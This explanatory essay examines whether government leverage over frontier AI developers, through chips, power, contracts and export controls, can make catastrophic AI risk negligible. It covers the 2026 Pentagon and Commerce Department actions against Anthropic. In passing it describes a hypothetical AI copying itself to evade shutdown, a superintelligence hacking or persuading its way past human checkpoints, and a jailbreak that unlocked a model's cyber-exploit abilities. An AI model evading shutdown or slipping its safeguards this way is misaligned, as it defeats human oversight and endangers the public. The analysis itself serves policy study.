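# Can government regulation of private AI developers make the risk of catastrophe negligible?

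## What is claimed, and how low is a negligible risk?

Some people who doubt that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe argue that governments will prevent one. Their argument concerns private companies, especially frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies need computer chips, electric power, contracts and legal protection, and governments have some control over all four. A government that can withhold these things, they argue, can make the companies behave safely.

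The argument contains both the claim that regulation lowers the risk of catastrophe and the stronger claim that the remaining risk is too small to worry about. The two are easy to confuse, but a law that halved the risk would still leave half of it, so evidence that regulation lowers the risk does not settle whether the remaining risk is negligible.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system contributes to mass death or damage on a very large scale, up to human extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both people who worry about AI risk and their critics switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" risk without saying how these differ. Swoboda and colleagues reserve "existential" for extinction, which is one kind of catastrophe and so cannot be more probable than catastrophe in general.

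Researchers usually divide the danger by cause into misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with an AI system. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known agents. The output was only a list of molecules, and an attacker would still have had to make and spread one. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and that they cannot stop or correct in time. A hypothetical example is a system with a badly specified goal that copies itself to other computers before its operators can shut it down, because it could not reach its goal while shut down. The distinction matters for regulation because rules against misuse have to deal with customers and people who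 steal the model, while a loss of control could begin inside the company before the model has any customers.

Governments have several tools for regulating AI developers. Disclosure rules require a company to publish or report facts about its models, tests and accidents. Licensing forbids an activity until a government has approved it. Audits have an outside party check whether a company does what the law or its own promises require. Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. Only licensing routinely requires a government decision before the developer acts. Liability can prevent harm only by deterring companies, and its deterrent effect is limited because no company can pay more than it owns.

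### The objection in surveys of AI risk scepticism

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts the arguments against worrying about AI into six classes. He lists "AI Regulation Will Prevent Problems" among the miscellaneous arguments, describing it as the claim that there is no need to worry about AI safety because government regulation will intervene and prevent problems. He replies that laws against hacking, computer viruses and spam have performed so poorly that it seems unreasonable to rely on such measures to prevent AI risk.

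The reply relies on a debatable analogy between spammers and AI developers. Spammers are numerous, hard to identify and easily replaced, whereas a frontier developer has a head office, investors and a large electricity bill. If the danger comes only from companies like that, the poor record of computer-crime law may be weak evidence of how well regulation would work on them.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey published two years later, gives the sceptics' reason for the objection, that governments have regulated other technologies and will therefore regulate this one. The survey groups this argument with others that use history to predict the future of AI, including a claim that regulation has historically resolved the conflicts over dual-use technology, which serves both good and harmful ends.

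In reply, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy repeat the comparison with spam and add other arguments. They argue that AI changes faster than legislation, so rules may soon be obsolete. AI risk is hard to assess, so legislators may make the rules too weak or too strong. Badly designed rules may alienate developers, who could then find ways to make their work harder to observe, and companies may move to other countries. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy put more hope in motives from within the field: social norms among AI designers, cooperation between developers, and review boards that examine research for possible harms.

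Most of these replies are arguments against regulation as a complete solution. They do not show that it fails to reduce the risk, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy themselves want review boards to work alongside regulation. The replies also mostly describe what could go wrong, with little evidence of how often it does. The sceptics' case is at least as poorly supported. Governments regulated earlier technologies, which is a reason to expect rules on AI but does not explain why those rules would succeed.

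### The dependence argument

The dependence argument holds that regulation of private AI will work because developers cannot operate without things that governments control. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short history of the debate on the online forum LessWrong, summarises a similar argument from Scherer (2015), who thought that AI could be open to regulation because governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in its development. It also describes the opposite view from McGinnis (2010), who argued that research on human-level AI is much harder to detect than nuclear weapons work because it can be done in a garage. The two disagree on the factual question of how large an organisation has to be to build something dangerous.

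Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Frontier developers need things that governments control.
2. Governments can therefore compel frontier developers to change their conduct.
3. Governments will compel them to be safe.
4. Developers under that compulsion can be safe.
5. No other actor poses the danger.

Regulation of private developers prevents the catastrophe if all five are true, but if any is false, the catastrophe could still happen, though the chance may be small.

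Premises 1 and 2 are about leverage, which is a government's ability to change a developer's conduct by granting, withholding or threatening to withdraw something the developer needs. A government has more leverage when the loss would affect the developer sooner and when the developer couldn't get the same thing elsewhere. The question "What do AI developers need from government?" tests both premises.

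Premise 3 concerns governments' motives. A government able to cut off a developer may still prefer to have the developer's products, its taxes or a lead over a rival state. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a proposal for private regulators under government oversight, concedes that powerful interests will lobby governments against regulation, particularly while states compete over AI. "Will governments use their power over developers for safety?" discusses these motives, and "Could the laws in force stop a dangerous model?" covers what governments have enacted so far.

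For premise 4 to hold, engineers must know how to make a model safe, and officials must be able to tell whether they have done it. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that people who want licences and audits must show that government is more capable of handling the problem than companies are, not just that companies put profit first. It adds that government may lack technical expertise, handle information poorly and respond too slowly. The demand for a comparison is fair, but it also applies to opponents of regulation, because a list of government's weaknesses does not show that companies would do better on their own.

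Premise 5 is the easiest to leave unstated. Armed forces, criminals, foreign laboratories and people who download open-weight models might all build or use dangerous systems. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify an open-weight model, because its trained parameters are available to download. *Regulatory Markets* predicts that as models spread across the internet, governments will struggle to impose rules on bad actors at home and abroad. The section "Which risks escape rules on private developers?" tests this premise. A related worry, which LessWrong attributes to Kaushal and Nolan (2015), is that regulation gives a speed advantage to any project willing to evade it. The section "Could regulation make a catastrophe more likely?" covers that worry.

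Philosophers have discussed a closely related argument, which concerns how AI systems depend on people rather than how companies depend on governments. Swoboda and colleagues call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly everything) could destroy humanity, it would have to pass several points at which people could stop it. They could decline to build it, keep control of the energy and chips it runs on, refuse it access to weapons, or switch it off.

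Swoboda and colleagues reject the checkpoints that come after such a system exists, because it could hack, persuade or copy its way past them. They find the decision whether to build it more promising as a checkpoint. But that checkpoint works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop anyone from building it. Both conditions carry over almost unchanged to the dependence argument, where recognising the danger falls under premise 4 and cooperation under premises 3 and 5.

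Both arguments also share a weak step. The checkpoints argument assumes that people will have an opportunity to intervene and concludes that they are able to prevent the disaster. The dependence argument similarly infers what governments will do from what they can do. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no frontier laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for in 2023. A defender of the dependence argument can accept this because the argument doesn't rely on voluntary restraint, but it does depend entirely on governments' willingness to act.

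### What counts as negligible

A negligible risk is one so low that further effort to reduce it seems unnecessary. There is no single numerical threshold, but regulators of other hazardous industries have had to set their own, and their published figures show roughly what "negligible" means in practice.

The United Kingdom's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, sorts risks into three bands. The top band contains intolerable risks, which an operator must reduce almost regardless of cost. The bottom band contains broadly acceptable risks. The middle band contains risks that people will tolerate for some benefit, provided that the operator keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). That phrase is based on a coal mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, in which, HSE explains, the Court of Appeal held that one must weigh the risk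 against the measures needed to eliminate it.

Risktec, a consultancy, gives the figures that hazardous industries generally apply. The highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. For both groups, the broadly acceptable level is 1 in a million a year. The Open University compares one in a million to about 30 seconds in a year. On that scale, 1% is more than three and a half days.

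Once a risk falls into the lowest band, the regulator expects less effort to reduce it further. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, explains how to work out what is required. In the middle band, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance values the prevention of one statistical death at about £1.65 million, in 2008 prices, and mentions a suggested upper limit of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit. At that limit, an operator might have to spend up to £16.5 million for each death it could expect to avert. In the lowest band, called "broadly acceptable", the required ratio falls to zero, so an operator that follows good practice need do no more, although it should at least consider obvious, cheap measures.

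An operator cannot simply assume that its risk falls in that band. HSE expects suitable controls for every significant hazard whatever the risk estimate, a proper assessment of the risk, and periodic review as knowledge changes. Someone who calls AI risk negligible in this sense is claiming that an assessment has shown it to be negligible, or would show it if done.

It is debatable whether the one-in-a-million line suits AI. HSE set out the general framework in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, and reports in the preface that the people it consulted accepted the framework as universally applicable. But in its document on nuclear power stations, HSE warned that exactly the same limits do not apply to every risk, because hazards differ between industries and people accept some more readily than others.

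The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy statement on safety goals held that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that an average person living near the plant already runs from all other accidents. It set the same 0.1% limit on the added risk of fatal cancer for the population near the plant. The limit on prompt deaths comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. Since nobody can observe so small a risk, the Commission also uses a benchmark that damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Core damage is a much milder event than mass death, because a containment building shields the public. But the benchmark applies to each reactor separately, so a country with 100 reactors that each just met it would face about a 1% chance of core damage somewhere every year.

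Aviation has the strictest figure of the three. US and European guidance for large aircraft requires that a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board, have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators started from a historical rate of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's own systems, and divided that tenth among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic failures. The figure covers one kind of failure on one aircraft for one hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would experience that kind of failure about once in 20 years.

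These standards measure different things, and the most important difference for AI is between individual and societal risk. Individual risk is the chance that a given person dies. Societal risk, as HSE defines it, relates the frequency of an event to the number of people it affects. Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people has a one-in-a-million risk of death every year. If the deaths are independent, about 8,000 people die each year and society survives. If the same individual risk comes from a one-in-a-million annual chance that everyone dies together, the average is still 8,000 deaths a year, but the possible outcome is human extinction.

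Under HSE's only published numerical criterion for societal risk, an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely more often than once in 5,000 years. To extend this to larger accidents, HSE's guidance for inspectors assumes that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, and it sets the broadly acceptable boundary a hundred times lower. HSE designed the rule for chemical sites, and even there its policy was not to enforce risk reductions on grounds of societal risk alone. If the rule were extended to an accident that killed a million people, the accident would be intolerable at a frequency above 1 in 100 million a year, and broadly acceptable only below about 1 in 10 billion. The threshold used in the arithmetic below, one in a million a year, is therefore a lenient test for an AI catastrophe.

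### How much risk regulation leaves

Residual risk is what remains after all safeguards, including regulation. A simple formula connects it to how far a rule reaches and how well it works:

residual risk = R × (1 − c × e)

Here R is the initial risk. Coverage, c, is the share of that risk that comes from actors and activities the rule applies to. Effectiveness, e, is the share of the covered risk that the rule removes. The rule therefore removes c × e × R, and the formula gives the risk that remains. In the dependence argument, premise 5 is the claim that c is very close to 1, and premises 1 to 4 together amount to the claim that e is also very close to 1.

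The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of the actual risk or of any law's performance. If a rule covers 80% of the risk (c = 0.8) and removes 90% of what it covers (e = 0.9), it removes 72% of the total risk and leaves 28%. Even if it removed all the risk it covers (e = 1), the uncovered 20% would remain. Better enforcement therefore can't reduce the remaining risk below 1 − c.

To meet a chosen target T, the product c × e must be at least 1 − T/R. Cutting an initial risk of 1% a year to one in a million is a 10,000-fold reduction, so c × e must be at least 0.9999. If coverage and effectiveness were equal, each would have to reach 0.99995. At most 1 part in 20,000 of the danger could then lie outside the rules, and the rules could fail to prevent at most 1 part in 20,000 of the rest.

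If the starting risk is 1%, regulation has to be almost flawless, but the requirement loosens as the starting risk falls. A product of 0.99 would be enough if the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 a year, and 0.9 would be enough if it starts at 1 in 100,000. Someone who already believes that AI is fairly safe can therefore find the dependence argument persuasive even if regulation is quite ordinary, but most of the reassurance then comes from the low starting figure.

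The formula also treats R as fixed. If a rule drove work to places it does not cover, or made developers more secretive, the initial risk or the coverage would change, and the calculation would overstate how much the rule reduces risk.

Time also matters, because a small annual risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 30 years, this is about 26% for an annual risk of 1% and about 3% for an annual risk of 0.1%. The table shows the same calculation for several levels of regulation, starting from an illustrative 1% a year.

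| Coverage (c) | Effectiveness (e) | Share of risk remaining | Annual risk | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | No rule | 100% | 1% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 28% | 0.28% | 8.1% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 20% | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.003% |

A constant annual risk is a simplification. If the danger is concentrated in a few years of rapid change, or falls as engineers learn, the 30-year column is wrong. Even without that column, the annual figures show that regulation can greatly reduce the risk without making it negligible. With c at 0.8 and e at 0.9, regulation removes 72% of the risk, but the annual risk that remains is 2,800 times the level that HSE treats as broadly acceptable for one person.

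## What do AI developers need from government?

There is a strong case that governments control things developers need and can therefore compel them to change their conduct, which are the first two premises of the dependence argument. A frontier developer runs data centres that it cannot hide or move quickly, employs people under national immigration law, and sells to customers who would stop paying if a government banned its product. The table lists the main things developers need.

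| What developers need | Who controls it | How fast a government could withhold it | What a developer could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mainly the United States, through export licences; also the other countries where key suppliers are based | Days for new shipments, but installed chips keep working | Older chips, rented computing, chips from rival states |
| Electricity, land and grid connection | Utilities, local planners, energy and environmental regulators | At once for a new site, by refusing a permit; much more slowly for a site already running | Power generated on site, or a site elsewhere |
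| Government contracts | The departments that buy | Days to months | Commercial customers |
| Visas for researchers | National immigration authorities | Days to months for new staff | Local recruits, offices abroad |
| Contract, copyright and liability law | Legislatures and courts | Usually years | Settlements, paid licences, insurance |
| Protection from foreign espionage | Intelligence and security agencies | At once, though the harm might stay hidden | Private security, which is weaker against states |
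| Access to markets | Each government in its own territory; a home government can also restrict exports | Hours to years | Customers in other countries |

### Chips

Chips are the strongest of these levers because governments can detect large collections of them and count them, and because very few companies make them, according to Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Algorithms have none of these properties, since anyone can copy one and email it abroad.

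Governments can detect large collections of chips because they use so much power. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, projected that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. The data centre would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the demand of a city of a million people. Regulators can also count chips by numbering and registering them, since they are physical objects. If officials know how many chips a company has and how long it runs them, they can estimate how much computation it could have used for training.

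Belfield finds that chip production is more concentrated than nuclear technology: many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* names the most important companies as Nvidia (American), TSMC (Taiwanese), ASML (Dutch) and Samsung (South Korean). They are based in different countries, so no government controls every step. The United States comes closest, because it also requires export licences for many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

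It can impose those licences very quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls within the Commerce Department, can send a company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence for a particular export, effective immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed for that market, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. The government relented within months.

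Export controls do not cover an American developer buying chips for a data centre in Texas, because the purchase involves no export. They also do not affect chips that a developer has already installed. Cutting off new supplies would delay its next model, perhaps by a year or more, but its existing models would keep running.

Belfield's proposal would close the first gap by making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight. A company that refused would not be allowed to accumulate enough of them for a frontier training run. The oversight would apply above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ floating-point operations, and would grow stricter in four areas:

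- **Training.** Developers would first notify the government of a planned run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before starting.
- **Security.** Developers would report how they protect their models from theft, and then meet set standards.
- **Data centres.** Companies would report large facilities and big computing jobs for foreign customers. Auditors would later receive usage reports, and inspectors might visit. One technique for detecting secret training is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a run that nobody has declared.
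- **Release.** Developers would share the results of their safety tests. Independent testers would then run their own, and regulators could eventually refuse to authorise a release.

Belfield would extend the same bargain to countries. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would certify national rules, and countries without certified rules could not import the newest chips. He compares this agreement to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

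The proposal's main attraction is that it would act before a dangerous model exists, because a developer without enough chips cannot train one. It would also affect few companies, since Belfield expects frontier regulation to concern only the five to ten largest. But governments would need new powers over domestic chip sales. Belfield also says the plan would be much less compelling if dangerous models came to need less computation or if developers could spread training across many sites. "Which risks escape rules on private developers?" covers those possibilities and chip smuggling. Just Security makes a similar proposal and cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, for the view that chip controls gain time but cannot be a long-term solution.

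### Power, staff, law and markets

Electricity is a slower way for government to influence AI developers because so many public bodies share control of it. A developer can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating its own power, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. But xAI still needed an air-quality permit for the turbines, which the county health department granted in July 2025.

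Governments can also offer electricity in exchange for information. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) study internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company before or without releasing it. They suggest that companies could tell the government about these models, including what they can do, how the company has tested them and what safety measures it has taken, in return for access to energy and better security. The government might learn things that a company would otherwise keep to itself, but the trade is voluntary, and a company that already has enough electricity and adequate security could decline.

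Developers do need better security. Belfield cites a scale from RAND, a research organisation, with five levels of protection for a model's weights (its trained parameters). He wrote that in 2024 no developer met even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. He thought that developers might need help from intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels, which are meant to stop foreign states. A government could therefore offer developers valuable protection, but a threat to withdraw it would not be very credible, because the government would suffer too if a rival state stole the model.

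Visas have a similar drawback. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, with two days' notice, on new petitions for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. A frontier developer can afford that for a researcher it badly wants. An outright ban on foreign staff would hurt developers much more, but it could also make models less safe. Rozenshtein points out that an export control on model weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government, and a ban could do the same.

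Copyright and liability can cost developers a lot of money, but governments cannot easily use them as threats. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated copies, and the company later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The lawsuit was private, so no official could have offered to drop it in exchange for better safety testing. A legislature could offer such a bargain, for example by limiting liability for developers that accept audits, but legislation takes time.

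Governments can apply pressure faster by restricting access to their markets, and even a medium-sized country can do this. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month, until OpenAI had changed its privacy notices and added age checks. But a developer that dislikes a country's terms can give up its customers there, so large markets such as the United States and the European Union have the most leverage.

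The best argument for the first two premises is that these dependencies reinforce one another. A developer that moved abroad to escape American rules would still want American chips, and would then need an export licence to get them. It would also need land and power there, and visas for the researchers it brought along. At most, the substitutes in the table let a developer exchange dependence on one government for dependence on another, which may be less demanding.

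The US government used two of these levers against Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon cut it off from military contracts, and the Commerce Department took its newest models off the market.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. It was also the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The two sides disagreed about what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to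 a court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The Pentagon first threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. The Biden administration had used the same law in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. It is much less clear that the law would let a government force a company to retrain a model or rewrite its terms of use, because that means demanding a product the company does not sell. The threat was also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's other option, declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, since using both would have meant calling Claude essential to national defence and also a danger to it.

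The government chose the supply-chain designation. On 27 February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Four days later Hegseth formally determined under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that the matter was urgent. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Hegseth also designated Anthropic under a second statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252.

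Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results differed because the two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under that section because a company openly enforcing its contract is not an adversary in this sense. She also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for criticising it.

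Section 4713 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", after words such as "sabotage", should mean something deceptive or subversive. She also thought the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor for honestly enforcing terms the government disliked.

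Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The September ruling stands for now.

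The designation affects far more than the original contract, though it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. National Law Review notes that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance" of a federal contract, and that nobody is sure what this includes. The ban might cover an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military project. Some contractors may therefore stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

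Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), though no court has confirmed the amount. But the appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion, and Adevărul reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. The Pentagon contract was worth about 0.25% of the amount raised.

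Anthropic did not give in either. After more than eight months of pressure, it still had the terms that started the dispute. The day after the listing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his reason, that Anthropic's terms still ruled out uses the Pentagon wanted.

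This is evidence against the second premise, at least for government contracts. The Pentagon acted within days and had a court ruling in its favour, but Anthropic could do without what the Pentagon was withholding. A developer with fewer commercial customers might have given in. The Pentagon was also pressing Anthropic to remove restrictions on its model, so even complete success would not have made the developer more cautious. "Will governments use their power over developers for safety?" discusses that problem and the military's own reliance on Claude.

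### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

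The Commerce Department issued the order to suspend them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June and required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, puts the time allowed at roughly 90 minutes. The Miami Herald reports that the letter warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

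The order was issued as an "is informed" letter, which BIS had previously used for chips. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

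Neither provision is likely to cover ordinary use of a chatbot. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it amounts to a "release" of the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review adds that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also notes that the rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

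The government might reply that a rival could ask Fable 5 millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, found the government's legal position plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers, such as information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks, could be controlled technology. But he pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which it would hardly have needed to do if the law already covered it. Members of Congress questioned the order in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), and a legal technology company sued on 23 June.

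The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing, had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. In Rozenshtein's summary of the government's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw let people operate a cyber weapon. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities.

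Anthropic described the same flaw as minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the suspension ended, reports that the technique led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is correct, the order did little to protect anyone, because attackers could get the same help from models that stayed online.

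The Commerce Department ended the suspension in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Before then, Anthropic had worked with officials and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, warn it of serious flaws and provide computing power for official tests.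 It did not say whether these promises were a condition of getting its models back.

This case supports the second premise much better than the Pentagon dispute does. Anthropic complied the same evening, even though it thought the order was a mistake, and changed its safeguards within three weeks. The order may also have influenced OpenAI, which limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that month to a small group of partners at the government's request, apparently without any formal order. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The Commerce Department used existing laws to get Anthropic's model withdrawn in an evening, though Just Security had written only that spring that no government could have stopped the company from releasing its predecessor, an earlier Mythos model.

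The order was imprecise because the department acted quickly. The department wanted to keep a dangerous capability away from foreign attackers, but its order took the model away from every customer, including American companies that used it to defend themselves. Inside Anthropic, the order covered only foreign employees, so American staff could keep using the model. That would be a serious omission if the danger were a loss of control that began inside the company.

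Because the order's legal basis was shaky, a developer willing to fight it might have persuaded a judge to block it, and a government that expected to lose might hesitate to issue another. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should pass a proper law if the government means to switch models on and off. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical evidence.

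Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the flaw was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such flaws by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. Officials could have used such scores to decide whether Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell. Export law let them stop the sale, but it didn't define what would make the model safe enough to sell again, and they relied on Anthropic's engineers to build the fix.

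## Will governments use their power over developers for safety?

The third premise of the dependence argument is that governments will compel developers to be safe. For the remaining risk to be negligible, this has to hold almost every time. If officials didn't compel developers to be safe in one dangerous case out of ten, regulation could remove only about 90% of the risk it covered, even if it worked perfectly in the other nine.

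### What governments need from developers

Governments also depend on developers. Even during its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. A military that relies on a model wants it to be available at all times and to carry out every lawful order, so the military has reasons to resist a safety rule that could take the model offline.

Civilian dependence may be just as hard to undo. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) argues that the most visible drawbacks of restraint will grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI. People who use AI companions, or who expect AI to produce medical breakthroughs, may oppose restrictions. To reduce these drawbacks, Barnett would let existing models keep running and restrict only the training of more powerful ones.

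Governments also want to stay ahead of rival states. In September 2026, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," using his new name for AI (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*).

Governments also want investment. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued in 1977 that business has a privileged position in politics even when no company lobbies. In a market economy, companies decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. Voters blame the government if jobs disappear, but officials cannot order companies to invest, so they try to keep companies willing to invest. Lindblom later called the market a prison because the penalty for disrupting it is automatic. Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) explains that many reforms lead to unemployment or a sluggish economy, which discourages change without stopping it completely.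 Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* finds the same privilege in the dealings between Elon Musk and the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested this theory with a formal model in 1988 and found that it was overstated. They concluded that, with the right taxes and transfers, private investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between workers and owners.

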